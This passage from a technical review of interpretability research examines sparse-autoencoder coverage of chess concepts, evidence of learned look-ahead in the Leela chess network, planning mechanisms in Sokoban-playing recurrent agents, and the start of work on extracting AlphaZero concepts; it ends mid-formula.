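The bias depends mostly on the square, while the match depends mostly on the position. In one example, the match highlights important pieces across the board, and the bias highlights squares that a rook on c1 could reach. Their sum directs attention from the rook to a pinned knight on c5. The bias also changes with the stage of the game. In one head of a Chessformer trained for Leela, it covers many kinds of piece movement early on and mainly king moves near the end. These examples describe attention, though, and the correlations don't show how much the match or the bias affects the chosen move.

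### What a low score can mean

When an SAE has no good feature for a property, either the SAE has missed it or the network doesn't represent it. A linear probe can often show which. A probe recovers the board from Chess-GPT's activations with an $F_1$ of 0.98, so the SAE's score of 0.85 is a failure of the SAE. For forks, the probe reached only 0.68. The network may represent forks in a form that a linear probe can't recover, or not represent them at all, and the SAE's low score is little evidence for either explanation.

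A property can also be present in the SAE but spread over many features. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied properties that vary continuously, such as temperature, which language models seem to represent along curves rather than single directions. An SAE can cover such a curve with many features, each responding to a short stretch. In practice, the SAEs divided some stretches too finely and covered others with several redundant features. Changing one feature may push the activations off the curve, which could explain why steering with single features often fails.

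Bhalla and colleagues tested language models and synthetic data, not games, and a piece is either on a square or not. A player's rating and the evaluation of a position do vary continuously, but the list of chess properties includes neither. Low coverage of piece placement is more likely due to the features that combine several pieces. These features could also help explain why Davis and colleagues had so little success editing the board with SAEs, since a feature for a pawn and a knight together is poorly suited to removing only the knight.

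The list of properties may also divide the board differently from the network. For example, Karvonen and colleagues found a feature that responds to a knight on e2 or e7. It may represent an opponent's knight on the e-file, one square in front of the opponent's back row, which is e7 when White is to move and e2 when Black is. A list based on fixed colours and squares would record two partial matches for what may be a single feature. The researchers scored only positions with White to move, which avoids this problem.

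Zhang tried to measure how much such a list leaves out. Because a single decision tree may be too simple to predict a feature, Zhang also fitted random forests of 100 trees. For 13 percent of the transcoder features and 20 percent of the SAE features, neither method reached an $F_1$ of 0.9. Zhang concludes that the list of descriptions is now the main obstacle, although some of these features may be accidents of training the dictionary.

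## Look-ahead in a chess network

Most of the concepts and features covered so far describe the current position, but a good move often depends on what happens next. Without tree search, a Leela network must choose its move in a single pass through its layers. One such network still reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess. It may rely on patterns in the current position, or some of its layers may work out future moves.

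Claims about look-ahead differ in strength. A network *represents* future moves if a probe can read them from its activations. It *uses* them if changing that information changes the move it chooses. It *searches* if it compares alternative lines of play and picks the best one. A network could look ahead without searching by following one promising line and falling back on a safe move if that line fails.

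Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether a Leela network represents and uses future moves, but not whether it searches. They used chess puzzles with known principal variations, so they knew which future move to look for. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the first move is the one the network has to choose, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the network's next move.

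### Choosing puzzles and altered positions

The network has 15 layers, each with 24 attention heads, and stores a vector of 768 numbers for each square. It normally receives previous boards as well as the current one. Jenner and colleagues retrained it slightly to work from the current board alone, because otherwise they would have needed a plausible history for every position they edited. Its playing strength stayed the same.

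They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and used a much weaker Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, to remove the easy ones. If the weak network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10 percent, they discarded the puzzle. They also required the full network to give each of these moves at least 50 percent, because if it failed a puzzle, they could not know which line to look for. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50 percent. This removed puzzles with several plausible replies, in which the third move would be unpredictable. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5 percent.

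Activation patching also needs an altered version of each position. If the two versions differ too much, almost every activation differs and patching reveals little. Jenner and colleagues therefore made one small change at a time by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. This gave a few hundred candidates per puzzle. They kept those that lowered the full network's probability for the correct move to below 10 percent but hardly affected the weak network.

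The researchers allowed a change to lower the weak network's log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by at most 0.2, where $p$ is the probability it gives the correct move. This is roughly a drop from 10 to 8 percent. They also discarded changes that clearly improved the player's position, such as placing the opponent's queen where the player could capture it. They then chose the remaining candidate that changed the weak network's move probabilities the least. The chosen change therefore matters for a reason that the strong network detects but the weak one mostly does not.

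### One puzzle, square by square

In the paper's main example, Black's king is on h8 behind a pawn on h7, and White's queen controls g8. White's only winning move is knight to g6, which gives check. Black has to capture the knight with the h7 pawn. This opens the h-file, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate.

The altered position differs only on h6. The rook on h4 can give checkmate only if the squares between it and the king are empty, so the altered position must have an added piece on h6. That piece blocks the rook, so the knight sacrifice no longer leads to mate.

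To patch one square, the researchers run the network on the original position but, at one layer, replace that square's vector with the one from the altered position. If $a_s^\ell$ is the original vector for square $s$ at layer $\ell$ and $\tilde a_s^\ell$ is its replacement, the effect is

$$E(s,\ell) = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p'}{1-p'}, \qquad p' = P\big(\text{knight to g6} \mid a_s^\ell \leftarrow \tilde a_s^\ell\big),$$

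where $p$ is the knight move's probability without patching. With 64 squares and 15 layers, there are 960 such tests per puzzle. Three squares matter most in this one:

| Square | Role in the puzzle | Where patching has a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| h6 | The only square that differs between the two positions | Early layers |
| h4 | Where the rook gives mate on the third move | Middle layers |
| g6 | Where the knight lands on the first move | Late layers |

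The results for h6 and g6 follow from how the network is built. At the start, only the vector for h6 contains any information about the change. At the end, the policy head scores each move using only the vectors for its starting and destination squares, so it reads g6 directly. But the architecture gives no special role to h4, the square where a piece will land on the third move. Patching h4 in a middle layer still makes the knight move less likely, even though the vector for h6 comes from the original position, in which the mate works. By that layer, information about whether the sacrifice works has reached h4, and later layers use it to score the knight move.

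The same pattern holds on average across the puzzles. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50 to 13 percent. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest effect in each puzzle among all squares other than the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. These largest effects averaged only 0.55, equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 percent. The comparison is demanding because it sets one square chosen in advance against the best of 61 others.

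The effect in individual puzzles varies a lot around the average. In an interview with Filan (2024), *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said that some of the filtered puzzles show almost no effect. He and his colleagues could explain many of these cases after looking at them, but he acknowledged that readers may not find this convincing. They also don't know why the opponent's move has so little effect. The opponent's reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or suppressing the best reply may not make the player's first move look worse.

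### How the information reaches the first move

For h4 to affect the knight move, some component has to carry information from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head separately, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8 percent of puzzles, its largest attention weight was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. They describe this as moving information "backward in time".

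Next they set this one attention weight to zero. In over 10 percent of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. A single weight can matter this much even though the whole network has about 1.5 million. But since the effect was this large in just over a tenth of the puzzles, this connection can't be the only route, or even the main one, in most of them.

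Like other chess transformers, this network has heads whose attention follows the moves of a particular type of piece. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360 heads. They suspected these heads help work out what a piece will do after its next move. In the example, rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares a rook there would attack.

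To test this, they used puzzles whose solutions continue beyond the third move, and stopped the heads for the piece that moves third from passing on information from that move's target square. They left the connection to the piece's starting square intact, so the network could still represent the third move. In 60 percent of these puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Doing the same in the heads for other pieces, or on a random square, had little effect.

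The choice of puzzles may inflate these results. In 83 percent of them, up from 47 percent before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player sacrifices a piece there. The effects are generally much stronger in these puzzles. In the other 17 percent, ablating L12H12's connection between the third and first moves has less effect than ablating the rest of the head. L12H12 may therefore specialise in sacrifices.

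### Reading the third move with a probe

Patching shows that the third move's target square matters, but not that the activations specify what the third move is. Jenner and colleagues tested this with a probe modelled on L12H12. Let $h_y$ be the vector for square $y$ and $t_1$ the target square of the first move. The probability that the third move lands on $y$ is

$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\big(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\big),$$

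where softmax turns the scores for the 64 squares into probabilities. The matrices $U$ and $V$ and the constant $c$ are learned. The probe is called bilinear because the score is linear in each of the two vectors. It works like an attention score, matching the first move's target square against every possible target of the third move.

The researchers trained the probe on 70 percent of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Applied after layer 12, it identified the third move's target square 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Another probe of this form then predicted which square the piece moved from.

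The probe evidence is correlational, whereas the patching and ablation results are causal. A network with random weights is also an easy baseline to beat. The third move of a sacrifice often follows from the arrangement of the pieces, so a probe might also be accurate on a trained network that only recognised common tactical patterns. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often makes the network play worse, but that other changes to the activations can do similar damage. He and his colleagues had not shown that adding a probe's direction makes the network choose a different planned move.

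The interventions show that information on certain squares affects the output, but calling it information about a future move is an interpretation. Together, the interventions and the probe are good evidence that the network represents the third move and uses it in many of these puzzles.

### Further ahead, and in more kinds of position

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves of the same network. To separate different kinds of puzzle, Cruz labelled each one by the squares on which its moves land. The example above is a 112 puzzle, because the knight and the pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands on a different square. The results differ considerably between types:

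| Type | What happens | Head with the strongest effect |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | L12H12 |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | None stands out |
| 122 | The player captures the piece that the opponent just moved | None stands out |
| 111 | All three moves land on one square | L11H10 and L11H13 |

Patching the third move's target square had the largest effect in type 112 puzzles, a smaller one in type 123 and the smallest in type 122. In type 111, the first and third moves share a square, so patching can't separate their effects. The fifth move follows the same pattern. Its target square mattered most when the third and fourth moves formed a sacrifice, as in 11223, and hardly at all in 11233, where the fifth move captures on the square the opponent just moved to. Cruz concludes that the network handles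 later moves with some of the same mechanisms as the third, although a few puzzle types don't fit. In 12334, for example, L12H12 carries information from the third move, whereas the rule predicts the fifth.

Head L12H12 plays a larger role when the line ends in checkmate, and a neighbouring head, L12H17, is more active when it doesn't. This suggests that the network looks ahead using several partly specialised mechanisms rather than one procedure that treats all positions alike.

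The paper's abstract states that the network can process information about the board up to seven moves ahead. This counts both sides' moves, so it covers the player's current move and next three. The evidence for the seventh move is weak. Patching its target square had only a small effect in most cases, and a probe could identify that square only slightly better than it could from a network with random weights. The evidence for the fifth move is much stronger, at least in some types of puzzle.

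The results for the opponent's moves show why causal evidence matters. Cruz's probes identified the target squares of the second and fourth moves with high accuracy, but patching those squares had no clear effect when they differed from the squares of the player's own moves. The network appears to represent the opponent's replies, but it may not use them, or it may use them in a form that patching single squares can't detect.

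### Does the network compare alternatives?

To look for signs of search, Cruz selected puzzles in which the network gives each of two first moves, A and B, a probability of at least 30 percent. Each move had to lead to a clear continuation, and the player's moves across the two lines had to land on four different squares. Only about 600 of more than four million Lichess puzzles met all the conditions.

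Patching the third move's target square in line B often made first move A more likely, and the reverse was also true. This is causal evidence that the network represents two lines at once and that both affect its choice. But it doesn't show that the network compares the lines with each other before the output. The policy head gives each move $m$ a raw score $l_m$ and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The log odds of A are therefore

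$$\log\frac{p_A}{1-p_A} = l_A - \log\sum_{m\neq A} e^{l_m}.$$

If patching line B lowers $l_B$, the log odds of A rise even when $l_A$ stays the same. This result fits a very simple search, in which the network scores several first moves by their continuations and the output layer picks the best. It also fits two independent pattern detectors. Cruz found that L12H12 mostly handled the two lines separately, and acknowledged that the study can't distinguish real planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

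Jenner described a related, unpublished test to Filan. In a few puzzles with two ways to start a mating sequence, he and his colleagues intervened on one or both of the starting moves. The network's evaluation stayed high when they disrupted only one, but disrupting both lowered it by more than the sum of the separate effects. Jenner suggested that the network may take the better of the two lines or compute something like a logical "or".

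Another possible explanation is that a predicted chance of winning can't rise above 100 percent. Suppose the log odds of winning are −1 without either mating threat, and each threat adds 4. The chance of winning is then 99.9 percent with both threats, 95 percent with one and 27 percent with neither. Removing one threat barely changes the prediction, while removing both lowers it sharply, even though the network only adds a fixed amount for each threat.

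More recent work also suggests that the network processes candidate moves in parallel. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, trained transcoders for the MLPs of a newer Leela network and a similar sparse substitute for its attention layers. They removed features one at a time and measured the effect on later features and on the probability of each candidate move. The features supporting each move formed a pathway through the network, and the pathways for different moves were largely parallel.

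In one of their positions, White has a mate in one with the queen. The network gives this move 28.8 percent and ranks a pawn capture higher, at 35.8 percent. Lin and colleagues trace this ranking to features that overweight defensive considerations around White's g2 pawn. A program that looked one move ahead and checked for mate would have found the queen move. However, as with the Hex agents, training gives no extra reward for a quick win, so a missed mate is weaker evidence against look-ahead if the other moves also win.

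### The case against learned search

*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), a post by the user p.b. on the forum LessWrong, argues that the network may have learned patterns that span several moves. In the example puzzle, it could learn that a knight move to g6 is promising when the enemy king is on h8, the queen controls g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it could learn exceptions, such as an enemy knight on g2 that guards h4. A detector for this pattern needs information about h4, so patching h4 would disrupt it too. According to p.b., real look-ahead should also work for combinations of moves that never appeared in training, while a pattern detector would work only if the training data included something similar.

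To test this, p.b. used problems composed for the German chess problem society Schwalbe, which differ from normal games and usually require calculation. After filtering, 1,895 problems with a single winning move remained, of which 1,274 were forced mates in fewer than ten moves. If the network calculates the mate, long mates should be harder for it than short ones, and its value head should predict a win whenever the network finds the right move.

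Neither prediction held. The network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of all problems, and it solved longer mates more often than shorter ones. For the mates it solved, its value head gave White an average winning chance of only about 40 percent, regardless of length, compared with about 30 percent for the mates it failed to solve. If White was far enough behind in material, the predicted chance fell to almost zero even in solved problems. In these cases, the network seems to have picked the right move without detecting that the move wins.

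Jenner replied that the problems were probably so hard that the network often found the first move because it looked natural, without detecting the tactic behind it. His team had used the weak network to exclude such cases. He also thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of the network's strength. He saw no sharp boundary around what counts as a pattern. A network could learn the knight sacrifice for exact squares, for its mirror image, or through a general rule that a pawn can't really protect a square if capturing there exposes its king. He placed Leela somewhere between a lookup table and a full search, and pointed out that the same attention heads matter across many positions.

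The value-head result is the strongest part of p.b.'s case, but it does not hold for the Lichess puzzles. In the final version of their paper, Jenner and colleagues repeated the interventions and measured the value head's predicted chance of winning instead of the move's probability. The results were similar, and ablating L12H12 lowered the log odds of a win by 0.49. Information about the third move therefore reaches the network's evaluation in those puzzles.

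The result about the length of the mates is weaker. p.b. suggests that short problems have more surprising first moves because the composer has fewer later moves to make clever. If so, the test can't separate the effect of length from the effect of a difficult first move. Many of the mates are also longer than five to seven single moves, and there is no evidence of look-ahead beyond that.

The post therefore doesn't dispute that a probe can read future moves from the activations, or that information on those moves' target squares affects the choice of move, although it explains the latter effect through patterns. It mainly disputes that the network searches, for which the evidence is weak in any case. p.b. acknowledges that the results would also fit a network that relies mostly on patterns and occasionally looks ahead.

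p.b. also proposed an experiment that could separate the two explanations. Researchers would train a network to choose moves and to predict forced mates, but leave one tactical pattern out of the examples for predicting mates. A network that looks ahead should still detect those mates, because it can follow its own move predictions to the final position. A network that recognises mates by pattern should miss them.

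### From selected puzzles to ordinary play

Each stage of the puzzle selection favours look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues removed positions that a weak network can solve, positions with several good replies and positions that the strong network gets wrong. They then chose alterations to the remaining positions that affect the strong network but not the weak one. This almost guarantees that patching will have a large effect somewhere but does not determine where, so the importance of the third move's target square is a real finding about these puzzles.

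These results don't show how often the network looks ahead in a normal game. Most moves in a game are not sacrifices with one forced reply, and Jenner has said that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, although he and his colleagues did not measure this systematically. The excluded failures also matter, because the results can't show whether the network looks ahead in the puzzles it gets wrong. Chess may also reward look-ahead more than most tasks, although researchers have found plans inside networks that play Sokoban.

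## Plans in networks trained to solve Sokoban

The evidence for look-ahead in Leela comes from selected puzzles and covers only a few moves. Sokoban requires looking further ahead, since a typical level takes about 30 steps. The DRC agent nevertheless solves almost all standard levels without a search program. Researchers have read its future moves from its activations dozens of steps in advance, made it follow a different route, and traced much of the process to individual weights.

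### An agent that does better when it waits

The agent learns from reward alone. It earns 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. Guez and colleagues compared it with networks designed for planning. After a billion training steps, the DRC agent solved 99 percent of the standard test levels. A network with a built-in model for simulating future moves solved 84 percent, and one structured like a search tree solved 57 percent. But a large convolutional network with no memory and no planning structure solved 96 percent, so a high score alone is weak evidence of planning.

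Guez and colleagues forced a Sokoban agent to stand still for up to 10 steps at the start of a level, so that its layers kept processing the same image. This raised the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved by about 5 percentage points. The delay didn't help a network whose memory had no spatial layout.

The research organisation FAR.AI later trained its own version of the agent, with 1.29 million parameters. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, six extra steps raised its success rate from 76.6 to 81.3 percent on medium levels and from 42.8 to 49.7 percent on hard ones. (Medium levels are ones that a smaller DRC agent failed ten times in a row, and hard levels are ones that a full-sized agent failed ten times.)

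An agent that plans should benefit from extra time, but so might an agent whose memory starts empty and needs a few steps to settle. Researchers had to look inside the network to tell which kind of agent they had.

### Reading the plan square by square

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes for two concepts, each defined for every square of the level. The first is whether the player will step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction. The second is whether the player will push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction. Each concept takes one of five values: up, down, left, right or never.

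These values depend on what the agent does next, so the position alone isn't enough to determine them. Bush and colleagues therefore let the agent finish each level and used the record to label every earlier position. The labels reflect what the agent later did, which may differ from the best solution. This suits the purpose because the agent's plan can be a bad one.

At all three layers, the probes were far more accurate than probes trained on the raw input. A probe that read only the 32 numbers in a layer's memory at one square was almost as accurate as one that read the surrounding 3-by-3 block. On the raw input, the larger block improved accuracy much more. The network therefore seems to store its plan for a square at that square, and a researcher can draw the whole plan as arrows on the level. The arrows usually form connected routes from boxes to targets.

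*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports similar results for FAR.AI's agent on hard levels. The probes reached an $F_1$ of 0.86 for box pushes and 0.72 for the player's movements. The box probe correctly predicted a push at least 90 percent of the time fifty steps before it happened.

The two agents are separate networks trained on different representations of the level, which makes the agreement more convincing. But the research teams overlap, since Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of all three studies of the agent's internal workings.

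### Making the agent follow another route

To test whether the agent uses the plans that the probes read, Bush and colleagues built levels with exactly two routes, a short one that the agent normally takes and a longer one that also works. In half of the levels the routes were for the player, and in the other half they were for a box. They made 25 levels of each type and rotated and reflected them to get 200.

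Each probe has a vector for each value of its concept. To steer the agent onto the long route, the researchers added the vector for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors of similar length from untrained probes.

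| Layer edited | Player's path | Player's path, control | Box's path | Box's path, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors used as a control mostly succeeded more often than one might expect, and their success rates varied widely between attempts. The agent has only two routes available, so anything that disrupts the short one may send it along the long one. The trained vectors still did much better. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the arrows decoded from the network also moved to the long route.

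These levels are simple, though, and the researchers repeated the "never" edit at every step. Keeping the agent on a route this way is easier than getting it to carry out a plan inserted only once.

FAR.AI's test was harder. The researchers took ordinary hard levels and tried to change the agent's next action at about 24,000 points. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they made the smallest change to the activations $h$ that raised the probe's score for the new direction to a chosen level $\alpha$:

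$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p),$$

where $p$ is the probe's vector. If the score is already high enough, nothing changes. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

With the box probe, the agent pushed the box in the new direction 49.3 percent of the time. Many failures occurred when the push would have left a box stuck against a wall. The researchers therefore also counted how often they could get the agent to make at least one of the three alternative pushes without such a mistake, and the figure rose to 82.5 percent. For the player's movements, the two figures were 7.1 and 20.7 percent, which suggests that the agent plans mainly in terms of boxes and works out its own steps from them.

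When the researchers stopped intervening, the agent usually found a better plan and followed that instead. It keeps updating its plan as it plays, so a single edit has a limited effect.

### What the agent does with extra time

The probes can also show whether the plan improves while the agent waits. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, during which its layers ran 15 more times, and decoded the plan after each run. Averaged over 1,000 levels, the decoded plan matched the agent's later behaviour increasingly well. The FAR.AI researchers found that the planned routes also became longer. Their agent solved some levels only when given extra time. Without it, the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early in these levels, which could block the rest of the solution.

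Bush and colleagues then asked whether plans and the benefit from waiting appear together in training. They saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they measured how accurate the probes were and how many more medium levels the agent solved when given five extra steps. The two were strongly correlated, and the agent benefited reliably from waiting only once the probes could read its plans well. This fits the idea that the agent uses the extra time to plan. But many abilities improve during the same period of training, so the correlation can't show that one causes the other.

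Stronger evidence comes from cycles in the agent's movement. The standard agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which lowers its reward and leaves the level unchanged. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* examines 13,702 of these cycles and argues that the agent, which has no action for standing still, uses them to gain time for planning.

Most cycles begin in the first five steps of a level. At the start of a cycle, the decoded plan had an $F_1$ of 51 percent, compared with 68 percent at the same point in other levels, so the agent tends to walk in circles when its plan is poor. The plan's $F_1$ then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 outside them.

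The researchers also forced the agent to wait for six steps at the start, which removed about 75 percent of the early cycles. In another test, they stopped the agent just as it was about to begin a cycle and made it wait for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60 percent of levels, the agent then took the same route as it had after walking the cycle, for at least 30 steps. This suggests that the walking itself matters little for most cycles. They then trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, and these agents replaced many of their circling steps with standing still.

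A network can represent a plan without memory. FAR.AI also trained a convolutional network that computes everything afresh at each step, and probes predicted its future box pushes with an $F_1$ of 84.5 percent. Its plan improved from layer to layer within a step but not from one step to the next, so waiting can't improve the plan. The DRC agent's memory lets it keep working on a plan it has already begun.

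### How the weights extend a path

Bush and colleagues watched plans form in handmade levels. The agent extended routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often working on several at once. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a corridor, which would have cut off access to another box and its target. It then switched to a longer route. These examples suggest an algorithm but don't show how the network carries it out.

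*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* looks for the answer in the weights. Each of the agent's three layers outputs 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers the size of the level. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and could read the plan from many of them without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that the agent will later push a box right from that square. Fifty-nine of the channels hold the routes of boxes and the player, and the researchers call these *path channels*.

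A convolutional layer updates each square from its neighbours using a small grid of weights, called a kernel. Let $R(x,y)$ be the value in a "box right" channel at column $x$ and row $y$. In idealised form, the kernels that extend a path do the following:

$$\text{forwards: } R(x+1,y) \mathrel{+}= w\,R(x,y), \qquad \text{backwards: } R(x-1,y) \mathrel{+}= w\,R(x,y).$$

The forward kernel continues a path in the direction of the push. The backward kernel adds the push that would have brought the box to its current square. Other kernels connect channels for different directions, which allows turns. Their weights are smaller, so a path goes straight unless something stops it.

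Both formulas also work for negative values. If a path runs into a wall, the network puts a negative value there, and the same kernels that extended the path carry that value back along it, which erases the path. Channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, so the strongest direction prevails.

The following small level shows how these parts work together. The player can push the box right and then down to the target. Pushing the box right twice traps it permanently in a corner at D2.

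| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | floor | floor | floor | floor | wall |
| **2** | player | box | floor | floor | wall |
| **3** | wall | wall | floor | wall | wall |
| **4** | wall | wall | floor | wall | wall |
| **5** | wall | wall | target | wall | wall |

Suppose that a path grows by one square per update and that there is only one channel for each direction:

| Update | Path from the box | Path from the target |
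|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Right" at B2 | "Down" at C4, since this push reaches the target |
| 1 | "Right" at C2 | "Down" at C3 |
| 2 | "Right" at D2 | "Down" reaches C2, but the older and stronger "right" suppresses it |
| 3 | The path reaches the wall at E2, where its value becomes negative | No change |
| 4 | The negative value spreads back and cancels "right" at D2 | No change |
| 5 | It also cancels "right" at C2 | "Down" takes over at C2 |

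The two paths now meet, and the plan is to push the box right from B2, then down from C2, C3 and C4. "Right" at B2 survives because "down" at C2 supports it through a kernel for turns, since pushing a box right from B2 is one way to get it to C2. The network only had to extend a path until it failed and let the failure spread backwards, without simulating the box getting stuck at D2.

The real network has several channels for each direction, spread over three layers, so a path can grow by several squares in one step of the game. Some of these are long-term channels, which hold pushes more than about ten steps away. The network needs them because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel, where it doesn't interfere with the earlier one, and moves to a short-term channel once the earlier push is over.

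### Testing the explanation

The FAR.AI researchers tested the role of the path channels by repeatedly erasing what they had stored from the previous update, while letting them respond to the current image. This lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 percent.

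Editing the channels directly also worked better than editing with probes. For the player's movements, success at changing the next action rose from 20.7 to 53.2 percent. For box pushes, it rose only from 82.5 to 86.3 percent. The researchers attribute the difference to the probes, which also gave weight to channels merely correlated with the plan.

To study how the network erases dead ends, researchers examined a 20-by-20 level in which the path from the target runs into a wall. When they made the negative values at the wall positive, the dead end remained, and the agent's plan went through the wall. They repeated this in 512 levels, at moments when part of a path was about to fade next to a negative value. Changing the sign kept the path from fading 85.1 percent of the time in long-term channels, but only 48.9 percent of the time in short-term ones, where suppression by other directions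 can also produce negative values.

The researchers also found that in levels much larger than those in training, the path signal fades before the two ends meet, so the agent could solve zigzag levels only up to 15 by 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that update its memory by 1.2 let it solve them up to 25 by 25, though larger factors could make the plan unstable. This repair is good evidence for their account of the mechanism, because they derived it from that account and didn't retrain the network.

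In four other agents trained from different random starting weights, an automatic method found similar channels and kernels. But the explanation is incomplete. The researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels. Even for the box channels, a linear model's predictions based on the level and the agent's future moves had an average correlation of only 0.66 with the real values. The researchers also don't know how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the player by a single square sometimes changes the plan.

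### Compared with chess

Researchers can read a planned route of dozens of steps in the DRC agent, change it, and identify weights that extend it. They know much less about look-ahead in Leela, where they can detect and disrupt a future move but haven't shown that they can replace it with another.

Part of the reason is that the DRC agent is smaller. It keeps 192 numbers per square, 32 in the output and 32 in the internal memory of each of its three layers, while Leela's network stores 768 per square at each of 15 layers. Sokoban also suits this kind of analysis unusually well. It has no opponent, so a plan is a single sequence of moves. Each push moves a box to a neighbouring square, and a convolutional kernel connects neighbouring squares. A chess plan can't be drawn as one set of arrows, because a bishop can cross the board in one move and the opponent may reply in several ways. Following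 a path from square to square may therefore not work for chess, even if Leela plans.

Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network trained to play a simplified version of Pac-Man, another grid-based game, but these results are preliminary. They say it is still unknown whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in a general environment.

### Is this planning?

The studies define planning differently. Guez and colleagues judge it by behaviour. A planning agent should handle new situations, learn from little data and improve with extra time. They suggest that if a network imitated a planning program almost perfectly, it would seem arbitrary to deny that it plans just because it works differently inside. But behaviour alone can't distinguish a plan from a good set of habits.

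Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. The probes and interventions are good evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence for evaluation was the weakest, since it consisted of selected examples of the agent dropping a bad route. The later work on negative values explains how some of these changes of route happen. To extend a path, the network also needs information about where a push will move a box, so its weights contain part of a learned world model.

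*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* distinguishes plans from search, which here too means comparing several plans and choosing the best. The researchers found no sign that the agent compared the values of plans, and concluded with low confidence that it doesn't search. The later weight analysis makes this less clear. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. Removing the weights between the two directions left both routes active.

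The agent doesn't seem to measure how good a route is when selecting one. In one test, the researchers gave it two partly completed routes, of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer one, although every step reduces its reward. It normally takes short routes because they connect first. But breadth-first search, a textbook method for finding shortest paths, also spreads outwards one step at a time and takes the first route to arrive, without comparing lengths, so the lack of a comparison is a poor reason to deny that the agent searches.

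*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* goes further and calls the agent a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. The paper treats the strength of a path as a learned measure of value. This interpretation is harder to accept because that strength doesn't reflect the penalty for each step, and the paper gives only a probable account of how the agent predicts its total reward.

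"Planning" is a fair word for how the agent finds a route for a box, because it represents future pushes before making them, drops some that can't work, and acts on what remains. Choosing which box to move first so that it doesn't block the others is harder than finding routes, and the evidence that the agent plans this order still comes mainly from its behaviour and from watching its plans change.

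## Finding concepts that people lack and teaching them

AlphaZero plays chess better than any person, so it may have learned concepts that people lack, in addition to the human concepts that probes can detect in its network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, by Lisa Schut and colleagues, describes an attempt to extract such concepts and teach them to some of the world's best players. Chess suits this work because centuries of recorded games give a fair picture of what people know. It is also easy to check whether a player finds AlphaZero's move, whereas testing a discovery claimed from a biological model usually requires a laboratory experiment.

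Schut and colleagues use "concept" more broadly than the earlier sections do, to mean a unit of knowledge that helps to solve a task, whether or not people can define it. They represent a concept as a direction in the network's activations.

### Vectors from better and worse lines

The researchers were looking for concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training. They took two versions of the program that differ by 75 Elo points and searched AlphaZero's own games for positions in which the two networks choose different moves. They then ran the tree search from each of these positions, which produces a best line of play and many alternatives that it visited less often or valued less.

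Let $\mathbf{z}_t^+$ be the activations at one layer for the position $t$ moves into the best line. Let $\mathbf{z}_{t,j}^-$ be the activations at the same depth in a worse line that branches off at move $j$. The concept vector $\mathbf{v}$ is the solution to

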